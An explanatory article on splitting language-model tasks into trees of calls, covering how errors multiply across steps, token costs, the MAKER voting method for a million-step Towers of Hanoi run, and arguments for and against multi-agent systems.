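# Hierarchical Task Decomposition with Language Models: Reliability and Compute Cost

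## How a tree of model calls works, and how its errors and cost are counted

Hierarchical task decomposition with language models means splitting a request into smaller tasks, splitting those again where they are still too big, and giving each of the smallest tasks to a separate model call. Further calls then combine their outputs into one result. For example, a program can produce a long report through twenty or thirty smaller requests, which together form a tree, instead of a single request for the whole report.

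Researchers disagree about whether the tree makes the result more reliable. Some argue that small pieces are easier to get right and to check. Others argue that a single model does as well or better when given the same amount of computation, and a third group argues that it depends on how long the task is. The dispute depends on how errors accumulate over many runs and how much computation the runs use, both of which can largely be worked out with basic arithmetic.

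### Calls, tokens and context

A language model takes text as input and continues it, and one such exchange is a model call. The input and output consist of tokens, short units that are often a word or part of a word, and providers charge by the token. OpenAI, for example, charges separate rates for input tokens, output tokens and cached input tokens (input that its servers have recently processed and kept).

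A model's context is everything it has before it during a call. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the context grows during a conversation. The user's prompt, along with any instructions or documents the provider adds, joins the context. The model generates its output from that context one token at a time, and the output joins the context too, where it remains for the next prompt. A single agent, meaning one model that works through a task step by step in one growing context, therefore has a longer context at every step. A call that starts a new conversation has none of this history, so it has the results of earlier calls only if the program copies them into its prompt.

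The context window caps the combined length of a call's input and output; Anthropic counts the whole request and the new output towards it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a window of 1,050,000 tokens and can write at most 128,000 of them in one call. A report of 8,000 tokens, roughly five or six thousand English words, takes up a sixteenth of that output limit. It therefore doesn't need to be split to fit, and splitting it is worthwhile only if the result is better or arrives sooner.

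### One report through a task tree

Suppose a town wants a report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The brief specifies the question, the intended readers and a length of about 8,000 tokens, and includes figures on the current fleet.

*ROMA* (2026), a framework from the company Sentient and four American universities, shows how a program handles such a brief. An "atomizer" call first checks whether the task is small enough to do directly. The bus report is not, so a planner call splits it into, say, four parts: costs, vehicles and charging, effects on air and noise, and a timetable with a recommendation. Each part then goes through the same procedure. The costs part might be split into purchase prices, running costs, work on the depot, and funding. When a piece needs no more splitting, a leaf call writes its paragraphs. Once all the pieces of a part are written, a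 merge call turns them into a finished section, and a last merge call turns the sections into the report. The program takes about a dozen lines, because the procedure for a task calls itself on each sub-task.

Trees can get much larger than this one. In Anthropic's own tests, *Claude Fable 5.2* coordinated hundreds of subagents (separate model runs under one lead model), and sometimes more than a thousand.

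A leaf call's prompt needs to include the larger task it contributes to. *J-Zero* (2026), a method by which models generate their own training tasks, contains a typical leaf prompt. It opens with "You are solving ONE subtask that is part of a larger task", then gives the full text of the larger task and the one sub-task to solve now. Without that context, the instruction "write the part on the depot" would not specify which town or how many buses. The text of the larger task goes into every call, so the user pays for it every time.

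A handoff is whatever one call passes to another. Handoffs go up from leaf to merge, but also sideways between sub-tasks, since the funding piece cannot start until the purchase price is known. *ROMA*'s planner therefore returns its sub-tasks together with their dependencies. For example, one sub-task might find the highest-scoring player and the next look up that player's age. Sub-tasks that don't need to wait for another's result run at the same time.

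Handoffs between calls also lose information. If the leaf call on purchase prices assumes forty buses but passes on only a total, the total may be right and the funding piece may still be wrong, because no later call sees that assumption. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, make the general point that a correct intermediate answer can omit assumptions the next step needs. Passing on the full reasoning would preserve those assumptions, but it would also pass on unchecked mistakes and give the next call more text to process. The merge calls in *ROMA* instead return a condensed result without the transcripts, to keep later calls' context small.

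### Splitting inside one call, and other varieties

A model can also split a task without a tree. In chain-of-thought prompting, it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the standard instruction "Let's think step by step" with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem" and a request to carry out the plan. On six sets of arithmetic problems, average accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.9%, and to 76.7% with more detailed instructions. The model was a version of GPT-3 that is now long out of date. It wrote the plan and solution in a single output, so nothing was lost in handoffs between steps, but a program also couldn't inspect one step before the model went on to the next.

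*Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the common methods by the number of calls, when the planning happens, and the shape of the plan. It describes ReAct as a loop that alternates between reasoning and actions such as a web search, and plan-and-execute as the multi-call counterpart of plan-and-solve.

| Method | Model calls | Planning | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | one | during the work | chain |
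| Plan-and-solve | one | before the work | chain |
| ReAct | several | during the work | chain |
| Plan-and-execute | several | before the work | chain |
| Plan-and-execute with dependencies | several | before the work | graph with parallel branches |

Planning before the work begins suits tasks with predictable parts. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a blog post, where an outline sets the sections before they are written. Other tasks change as results arrive. *ReAcTree* (2025), a system for agents that act in complex environments, starts with one node for the overall goal, and its agents add nodes as needed. The bus report could be planned either way. If the price research shows that the town can afford only ten electric buses, a plan made at the start will still contain a piece on charging the whole fleet. A planner call made after the prices arrive can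 leave that piece out, but waiting for them takes time. *ROMA* falls somewhere in between, because it makes the top plan before any writing and the lower plans later.

The branches of a task tree are different parts of a job, and the result depends on all of them. In Tree of Thoughts, a search method, the branches are alternative attempts at the same problem, and the search pursues the promising ones. Self-consistency, a simpler method, samples many complete answers to the same question and keeps the most common one. Besta and colleagues reserve the term "graph" for structures in which several branches can feed into one later step, such as sorting a long sequence by splitting it, sorting the parts and merging them. By that definition a task tree with merge calls is a graph, though it is rarely called one.

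### Where the idea comes from

Since the 1970s, researchers in automated planning have built programs that break a compound task into simpler ones until only directly executable actions remain. People wrote the rules for splitting tasks and explicitly defined the conditions under which each action could run. A planner call instead generates its split on the spot in ordinary language, and nothing guarantees that the sub-tasks together will accomplish the original task.

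The language-model versions date from 2022. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, prompted a GPT-3 model to list the sub-problems of a task and then solve them in order, with the earlier answers in each new prompt. When the task was to join the last letters of twelve words, the method got 74.0% right, against 31.8% for chain of thought. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, came closer to today's trees. A "decomposer" prompt sent each sub-task to its own handler, which could split it further or could be a piece of ordinary code. To reverse a long list, the system halved it repeatedly until the pieces had three items, reversed those and merged them. The accuracy figures are now out of date, since they come from models that struggled to pick the fourth letter out of a word. Zhou and colleagues'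 analysis of the remaining errors on the letter task has dated less. Very few were wrong letters, and most arose in the joining, where the model dropped or added a letter.

### How errors multiply

If a task has s steps that each succeed independently with probability p, and the task succeeds only if every step does, then it succeeds with probability p^s. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for making business workflows reliable, calculates this for a model that gets 99% of its steps right. The model completes 90.4% of 10-step tasks, 36.6% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. Even at 99.9% per step, about one 100-step task in ten fails.

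The independence assumption is stronger than necessary. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses the general form, which always holds, in which the overall chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Using an average for p is riskier. If half of all tasks have no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average step succeeds 99% of the time. That average predicts that 37% of 100-step tasks will succeed, but 57% do, because the errors are concentrated in the hard half.

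The condition that every step must succeed matters more. It fits a long calculation but fits a report poorly, since one bad paragraph about the depot doesn't affect the other pieces. For a report, the expected number of bad pieces, s × (1 − p), is often more useful.

Splitting a task among several calls does not in itself change its chance of success, which is the product of the success rates of the steps, whichever call carries out each one. A single call that works through 100 steps at 99% each succeeds 37% of the time, and sixteen leaf calls that share those steps at the same rate also succeed 37% of the time. The whole tree does slightly worse because planning and merging are steps too. Ten extra calls at 99% each lower its success rate to 33%.

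So splitting has to change something else. It may raise p, because a call with a short prompt and a single job makes fewer mistakes than a call deep into a long text. If the 100 steps go from 99% to 99.5% and the ten extra calls stay at 99%, the tree succeeds 55% of the time. Splitting may also let the program check intermediate results and discard bad ones before later steps use them. Suppose a check catches nine errors in ten, never rejects a correct result, and triggers a fresh attempt after each rejection. Then only about one accepted result in a thousand is wrong, and success over 100 steps goes from 37% to 90%. This takes about one extra attempt per task on average, plus the compute for the checks.

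Liu and colleagues, in their analysis of reusing intermediate results, prove a general version. Suppose the check rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, at most a fraction α of accepted results are wrong, and the program gives up on a step after R rejected attempts. Then all N steps in a chain are correct with probability at least [(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N. More retries shrink ρ^R but not α, because a wrong result that passes the check never triggers a retry. For the formula to guarantee 95% over 100 steps, α has to stay below roughly one in 2,000, which is hard to achieve when checking prose.

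The same paper explains that repeating the whole task helps less than repeating each part separately, because one run may get only the first part right and another only the second, so neither run is correct. For example, if a task has two parts and each attempt at a part is right half of the time, four complete runs have a 68% chance of including a fully correct one. Four separate attempts at each part take the same amount of work and have an 88% chance of including a correct version of both. Both methods still need a way to recognise the correct version.

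All of this requires a value for p. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents MAKER, a system that makes steps more reliable by voting among repeated runs, and estimates p by testing the model on a random sample of steps. The task is the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where the researchers know the right move at every step, whereas a report on buses has no such answer key.

### What the tree costs

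The brief for the bus report runs to 1,500 tokens. A single call therefore takes in 1,500 tokens and writes 8,000.

The tree in this example splits the work four ways at each of two levels. One planner call divides the task into four parts, and four more divide those parts into sixteen pieces. Each planner call writes a 300-token plan. Sixteen leaf calls then write 500 tokens each. Four merge calls each rewrite four pieces as a 2,000-token section, and a final merge call rewrites the four sections as the finished report. That makes 26 calls. The count below ignores the plans as input because they are short, and it assumes that no separate calls decide whether to split.

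| Calls | Number | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planner | 5 | 7,500 | 1,500 |
| Leaf | 16 | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| Merge, sections | 4 | 14,000 | 8,000 |
| Merge, whole report | 1 | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Tree in total | 26 | 55,000 | 25,500 |
| Single call | 1 | 1,500 | 8,000 |

The brief alone accounts for 39,000 of the input tokens, because all 26 calls carry it.

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for every model in Anthropic's *Pricing* and for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each output token counts as five input tokens, the single call costs as much as 1,500 + 5 × 8,000 = 41,500 input tokens, and the tree costs as much as 55,000 + 5 × 25,500 = 182,500. At Fable's prices, the single call costs 33 cents and the tree costs $1.46, about 4.4 times as much.

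The merge calls cost the most because they write 16,000 of the 25,500 output tokens, all of it repeating text the leaf calls already wrote. Joining the pieces with a few lines of code instead removes the five merge calls and lowers the tree's cost to 31,500 + 5 × 9,500 = 79,000, about 1.9 times that of the single call. But then no call has the whole report as input, so if the costs section assumes forty buses and the timetable assumes thirty, the inconsistency stays in the final report.

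Caching reduces the cost of repeating the brief. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store a prompt's opening for five minutes and, for Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the input price to read it back. If all 26 prompts begin with the brief, and the provider caches text this short, the cost of the tree with merge calls drops from 4.4 to about 3.5 times that of the single call, and the cost of the tree that joins with code drops from 1.9 to about 1.2 times.

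Reasoning tokens, by contrast, raise the cost. Current models often reason at length before they answer, and Anthropic's *Context windows* places that reasoning in the output phase of a turn. A planner call that returns a 300-token plan may generate many times that number of tokens, so measured costs can differ a good deal from this example.

Because the sixteen leaf calls can run at once, the wait depends only on the longest path through the tree. If model calls merge the pieces, that path is 300 + 300 + 500 + 2,000 + 8,000 = 11,100 output tokens, compared with 8,000 for the single call. If code joins them, the path is 1,100 tokens, and the report arrives in about a seventh of the single call's time, provided that no piece has to wait for another.

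## The case for splitting: small steps can be checked

The tree in the bus example cost up to 4.4 times as much as the single call. The extra cost is justified only if the pieces come out better than they would have as parts of one long output. Supporters of splitting give two reasons to expect this. First, a model tends to get worse at a task the longer it works in one context. Second, a very small piece of work often has an answer that several runs can agree on, so a program can catch mistakes by comparing runs. The best evidence for this view is an experiment from November 2025, in which a cheap model made more than a million consecutive moves in a puzzle without an error.

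### Why one long run goes wrong

If every step succeeded with the same probability p, a run would have a 50% chance of having no errors after ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from this formula and shows that real models can do much worse than it predicts.

Their task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between -99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even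 the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake carried forward can't explain the drop. To test whether the drop came from the length of the text or the mistakes in it, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and chose what share of them to make wrong. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers.

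Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Larger models coped better with length. Those with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long correct history almost perfectly, but they still got worse when the history contained errors.

Shortening the context reduced the problem. Gemma3 12B kept going for longer when the program left only its most recent turns in the context. Dropping older turns is safe here because the running total contains everything the next turn needs. Asking models to recheck their total at every turn helped much less, because the rechecks filled up the context and contained errors.

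Models that reason before they answer are the main difficulty for this argument. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a reasoning model could look up and add in one turn while getting at least 80% of the totals right. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones may well handle more.

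Even with GPT-5's result, splitting could still help, but only on very long tasks. If the model's errors are spread evenly, an 80% success rate over 2,176 steps means about one error in 10,000 steps, so a run of a million steps would contain about a hundred errors.

### One step per call

The million-step experiment uses the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2^D - 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks need 1,048,575. Researchers at Apple had tested the leading reasoning models of early 2025 on the puzzle, and according to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), those models failed completely beyond about eight disks (255 moves). No model could write out the 20-disk solution in one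 call, because at ten tokens a move it would take about ten million tokens, and GPT-6 Astra can write 128,000 in a call.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, describes how their system, MAKER, completes the task.

Each call makes one move. Its prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of all the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it alone. The model works this out in writing, then states the move and the resulting position. The program copies those two items into the next prompt and drops the rest, so the millionth call has a context no longer than the first, and confused reasoning in one call never reaches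 another. The handoff loses nothing the next call needs, because the position and the previous move determine the next move.

For each move, the program runs the same prompt several times and counts identical answers. It accepts an answer once that answer is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3, the program accepts an answer immediately if the first three runs agree. Otherwise, it keeps running the prompt until one answer leads by three votes, for instance four to one.

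Before the vote, the program discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks again. It could easily repair a misplaced bracket instead, but Meyerson and colleagues suspected that a model that gets the format wrong has often got the move wrong too. The format check also rejects any position in which the twenty disks don't each appear exactly once.

### The odds of a vote

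Suppose each run independently gives the right answer with probability p, and all the wrong runs give the same wrong answer. Agreement among the wrong runs is the worst case, because otherwise their votes would be split among several answers.

The right answer can win by k votes to none, by k + 1 to one, and so on. In general it wins with w + k right votes and w wrong ones, and any particular order of those votes has probability p^(w+k) × (1 - p)^w. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and the reverse. This gives an order in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 - p)^(w+k) × p^w. The first probability divided by the second is (p/(1 - p))^k, whatever w is. The odds on the right answer are therefore (p/(1 - p))^k to one, which means that it wins with probability

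1 / (1 + ((1 - p)/p)^k).

If all s steps of a task have to be right, the chance of success is the chance of getting one step right raised to the power s, or (1 + ((1 - p)/p)^k)^(-s).

At p = 0.99, the odds that the correct answer wins are 99 to one with a required lead of one vote, and each further vote of required lead multiplies them by 99. Each vote raises the correct answer's lead by one with probability p and lowers it by one with probability 1 - p, so the lead grows by 2p - 1 = 0.98 per vote on average. A lead of four therefore takes about 4/0.98 = 4.1 votes, with one call per vote.

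| Required lead k | Chance that the vote on one step goes wrong | Chance that a million steps are all right | Calls per step |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

So with four times as many calls, a task that would almost certainly fail becomes nearly certain to succeed. A task 99 times as long needs a lead of only one more vote, so with k = 5 a model with this error rate would have the same 99% chance of completing 99 million steps. In general, the required k grows with the logarithm of s.

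The waiting time grows faster. Votes on one move can run at the same time, but each move can't begin until the previous one is settled. If each call takes five seconds, a million moves take about two months.

### What larger pieces cost

A program could also ask for m moves per call and vote on the whole piece. The call gets all m moves right with probability p^m. Its likeliest wrong answers contain one slip, and in the simplest model each of those has probability (1 - p) × p^(m-1). The right answer is still p/(1 - p) times as likely as such a rival, so the vote on a piece is as safe as the vote on a single move. There are s/m pieces, and the general formula is

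chance of success = (1 + ((1 - p)/p)^k)^(-s/m).

This simplification makes large pieces look better than they are, because it allows each piece only one wrong alternative, while a ten-move piece can go wrong in ten places. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that it works against their own method.

The cost is what rules out very large pieces. Let c be the cost of one step of output, so that a call costs c × m. The share of calls that return either the right answer or its rival is p^m + (1 - p) × p^(m-1), which simplifies to p^(m-1). All the other calls contain some other combination of slips that hardly ever recurs, and their votes count for nothing. Each useful vote therefore costs c × m / p^(m-1). A piece needs about k/(2p - 1) useful votes and there are s/m pieces, so m cancels everywhere except in the exponent:

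total cost ≈ c × s × k / (p^(m-1) × (2p - 1)).

The cost is 1/p^(m-1) times that of one move per call. The table shows this factor for the worked example's 99% accuracy and for 99.78%, the accuracy the researchers measured for the model they used.

| Moves per call | Cost factor at p = 0.99 | Cost factor at p = 0.9978 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | 9 |

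At 99% accuracy per move, only about one call in 23,000 gets a thousand moves right, and the program would need several such calls before it could pick a winner. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), which uses agreement between runs to train models, proves the same effect for ordinary problems. If the final answer depends on every step, two attempts at an n-step problem agree with probability at most q^n, where q is the model's accuracy on its easiest step. Voting on whole solutions therefore becomes useless at a length where voting on individual steps still works.

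The right-hand column, for an accurate model, gives less support to one move per call. Pieces of ten moves take only 2% more compute under the formula, which leaves out the prompt sent with every call. A program that asked for ten moves at a time would send the rules and the strategy a tenth as often, which would probably save more than the 2%. That holds only if p stays the same when the model writes ten moves in one output, and Sinha and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt this for models that don't reason first. The arithmetic therefore supports small pieces, but not specifically pieces of one step. Without voting, the best size follows from a different calculation, which is covered under the case that the answer depends on the length of the task.

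### The million-step run

From each candidate model's error rate on a random sample of steps, the researchers calculated the k that gives a 95% chance of solving all 20 disks, and from k and the token prices the cost. Meyerson and colleagues projected these figures at the prices of October 2025:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Errors per step | k needed | Projected cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
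| gpt-oss-20B | $0.20 | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | $1.60 | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | $4.40 | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| Qwen3-235B | $0.60 | 23% | 15 | $11,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | $1.70 | 5.7% | 6 | $14,600 |
| Kimi-K2 | $3.00 | 3.9% | 6 | $22,900 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | $0.40 | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5.00 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |

A model's price was a poor guide to its reliability on this task. Claude Haiku 4.5 costs three times as much per token as gpt-4.1-mini but made about eighty times as many errors. The cheapest model per token, gpt-4.1-nano, was not good value either, because it needs a lead of 29 votes on every move. Llama-3.2-3B got every sampled step wrong, which voting cannot correct.

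The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that reasons before answering only when the prompt leads it to. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper, but OpenAI's service was more dependable for millions of calls. They set k = 3, which by the formula gives a 99% chance of success, compared with less than 1% for k = 2.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. After the first three rounds of votes, the number of unsettled moves shrank by a roughly constant factor per round, as the theory predicts, so the first three calls per move used nearly all the compute. A simpler rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes would also have solved the puzzle. One successful run could be luck, so a million votes that behaved as predicted are much better evidence than the final result.

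At step 10,241, MAKER needed 18 rounds of voting to choose a move. The smallest disk was on the first peg, disk 13 was alone on the second, and the third had disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. The right move was disk 2 onto disk 13. Some runs read the list of disks on the third peg from the wrong end, took 14 for the top disk, and moved 13 onto it. One wrong answer then listed disk 13 at one end of the third peg, and another listed it at the other end. MAKER counts two answers as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match, so the wrong votes were split between two candidates. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more votes.

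The run also shows why discarding long answers helps. In the first two rounds, the researchers let answers run to 2,048 tokens to see what the long ones contained. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, against about one in a thousand for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model mistook a disk in the middle of a stack for a movable one, found three legal moves where the strategy guarantees exactly one, and reasoned in circles until it reached the token limit.

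Long and malformed answers were too rare to change the average error rate much. They had a larger effect on the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, this should have happened on one or two moves in the whole puzzle. It happened on far more when long answers were allowed and a parser repaired bad formatting. Discarding these answers removed a good part of the excess.

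### Mistakes that runs share

The formula depends on runs making their mistakes independently. Meyerson and colleagues checked this beforehand by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and no step came out wrong both times. That is the expected result if errors are independent, since at an error rate of 0.22% both runs would fail on only about one step in 200,000. But the check is weak, because a sample of that size would also miss a few unusually error-prone steps in every million, such as step 10,241.

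If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one on some step, more votes make an error more likely. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that the probability of the right answer losing then tends to one as the number of votes grows. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that when voters share their training and blind spots, the majority's error rate never falls below the share of circumstances in which the whole group is more often wrong than right, however many of them vote. That share has to be tiny for a chain of a million steps to succeed. If the group is usually wrong on one step in 100,000, the chain contains about ten such steps, and the system fails at every value of k.

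Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where this happens. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces on a row of 2n + 1 cells must swap places in (n + 1)^2 - 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé supplied the winning strategy, as MAKER does, and had OpenAI's o4-mini make one move per call. The table gives the percentage of runs that solved the whole puzzle.

| Method (o4-mini) | n = 11, 143 moves | n = 12, 168 moves | n = 13, 195 moves |
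|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One move per call | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with votes to a lead of three | 76 | 16 | 0 |
| LEAD | 100 | 56 | 76 |

The same model's error rate on the Towers of Hanoi was low and even, at most 8% on any step with up to 12 disks. On the checkers puzzle, it made almost no mistakes on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. On those moves, voting selected the wrong answer, and later calls could not correct it because each call receives only the position passed to it.

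The hard moves required the model to copy a long row of identical letters, one for each red piece, and it left one out. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue piece instead. In the Hanoi prompts every disk has its own number, which makes copying easier, so some of MAKER's reliability may come from the notation. Some may also come from the parser. Pushkin and Abbé gave their baseline MAKER's voting rule but not its discarding rule, and doubted that discarding would catch systematic errors. But a parser that counted the pieces, as MAKER's parser checks the disks, would have caught the errors they describe, because those boards were too long or too short. Nobody has published that test. Such a parser would still miss a wrong move that left the right number of pieces on the board.

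LEAD's remedy is to give each call a little more to do. When the votes on a move disagree, LEAD has the model write out eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and also from the one before it. It then takes votes only from the runs that fit the moves already made. When the model gets a move wrong at the start of a sequence, it often gets the same move right in the middle of one. To get this improvement, LEAD used about 7.0 million tokens per attempt at n = 13, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone and 0.46 million for a single call per move.

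Pushkin and Abbé also tried a compromise between one move per call and one long run. The model chooses how many moves to make, then starts afresh from the position it has reached. One move per call generally did better, but GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on the larger puzzles.

By a common rule of thumb, N correlated votes are worth N/(1 + (N - 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two runs. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of a mathematics competition for AI systems, eight attempts at a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent ones. Most proposals for making errors independent vary something between runs. The study tried giving each voter a different strategy, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, which changed the score by at most two points. Replacing a weaker model with a stronger one changed it by eight.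 Mixing several models looks more promising. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models make errors on largely different moves, so when one model is wrong, the others would often be right.

Voting also helps less when every vote is based on the same faulty history. Sinha and colleagues tried a majority vote at each turn of their adding task, using a Gemma3 12B model that answered directly. They gave the votes a combined token budget equal to that of one run with written-out reasoning. Voting helped slightly, but reasoning helped far more. MAKER is consistent with this result because each of its votes starts from a clean prompt and includes several hundred tokens of reasoning before the answer.

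### A puzzle with a known plan

One objection to the million-step run is that the task doesn't require a language model. A program of a few lines produces all 1,048,575 moves in about a second and needs no voting. Brooker (2025), in *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, argues that the important question is whether systems built with language models can play such games, and that they have been able to for several generations of models. His example was a Towers of Hanoi game that he asked an AI coding tool to build.

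Meyerson and colleagues reply that their aim was to see how long a chain of model calls can stay correct, not to solve the puzzle. They wanted a task that they could lengthen at will, with a known right answer at every step. That is a fair defence, but it narrows what the experiment shows. When the rule for each step is clear enough to write down, code uses less compute and does not make mistakes. MAKER's method is useful for steps that are too loosely defined for code but still have one definite answer, such as deciding which clause of a contract an invoice falls under.

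They also respond to the objection that real work can survive a few errors. They argue that requiring zero errors exposes rare failures that a looser standard would hide, and that some safety-critical systems cannot tolerate any errors. Step 10,241 supports the first argument. But a task that tolerates errors needs less voting, or none, which weakens the case for using three or four times as much compute.

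A second limitation is that the researchers supplied the plan. They distinguish insight (working out a strategy) from execution (following it), and say that they tested execution. Cognizant describes planning and generating ideas as the next step. In a task tree for the bus report, the planner call has to produce the plan, which MAKER's designers did by hand.

Voting also requires answers that match. Two runs that make the same Hanoi move write the same few numbers, but two correct programs can look quite different. *DIANOIA* (2026), which studies systems of several cooperating models, reports that voting over five samples added 2.0 percentage points on a set of short programming problems and 0.5 on a test of function calls. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using another model call to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. That may work for code, which one can also check by running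 it. Paragraphs of a report hardly ever match, so how to check them is a much harder question that needs separate evidence.

In a small experiment on multiplying large numbers, the researchers had gpt-4.1-mini split the problem itself instead of following a supplied plan. One set of calls proposes 2k - 1 ways of splitting the problem into two simpler ones, each with a rule for joining the two answers. Other calls vote until one proposal has k votes. The system repeats this procedure on each of the two problems, down to a depth of five, then solves the smallest problems and joins the results by the same process of proposing and voting. Accuracy rose with k, reaching 100% for pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% for pairs of six-digit numbers.

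So models can do the splitting in at least one domain, and voting helps there too. Multiplication is an easy case, because textbooks explain how to break it up and each partial result is a single number. The method also needs many calls. A tree that used all five levels would have 32 smallest problems, 31 splits and 31 joins. With k = 3, each of those 94 points needs five proposals and at least three votes, so one multiplication would take at least 750 calls. If the same system had to plan the bus report, its first vote would be on how to divide the subject, which has many reasonable answers and no single correct one.

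## The case against splitting: one model can use the same compute as well or better

MAKER could hand every move to a separate call because its designers had settled everything else in advance, so no call made a choice that another call needed to know about. Most requests leave many choices open. If sixteen calls write the bus report, each one picks a fleet size, price year or tone wherever the brief doesn't specify one, without seeing the others' choices.

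Critics think splitting a task harms reliability more than the shorter contexts help it. Some base this on experience with coding agents. Others cite a theorem in information theory, which two Stanford researchers have supported with an experiment that gave one agent and five kinds of multi-call system the same reasoning budget.

### Workers that make conflicting choices

Walden Yan is a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a request for a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. A lead agent assigns the moving background to one worker and the bird to another. The first worker misreads its task and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the mismatched pieces.

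Yan argues that copying the original request into every worker's prompt is not enough. Before the lead agent splits the work, it has usually talked with the user over several turns and looked things up, and any of those details may change what a sub-task means. He therefore wants each worker to have the full record of the earlier steps. Workers running at the same time can still conflict even with that record, because "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". For example, two workers who both understand the game can still draw it in different styles.

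His default is a single agent in one continuous context. For tasks too long for that, he suggests using a separate model to compress the history into its key events and decisions, which he says is hard to get right. This compression is also a handoff, so it too can drop something that matters later. He accepts helpers that only answer questions, as Claude Code's did in June 2025, because they make no choices that the main agent's code has to match.

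The essay contains no measurements and relies on Cognition's experience with the models of mid-2025. But in March 2026 the company released a feature that splits tasks. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes how one Devin divides a large task among others that work in parallel, then resolves conflicts and compiles the results. Cognition gave the same reason as supporters of splitting, that context accumulates in one long session and the agent loses focus.

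A month later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, narrowed his position. He still thinks that groups of agents writing in parallel are fragile, and calls loose networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". But he reports that it works to have one agent write while others contribute advice and checks. Devin's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each code change Devin submits, and about 58% of them are severe. It does best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code.

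That finding seems to conflict with Yan's earlier advice to share everything. He attributes the result to the reviewer's short context, which isn't filled with hours of commands and abandoned attempts. The writing agent then filters the reviewer's findings against the user's request. Yan doesn't report how many bugs the writing agent would find if it spent the same tokens rereading its own work, so we can't tell whether a separate reviewer does better for the same compute.

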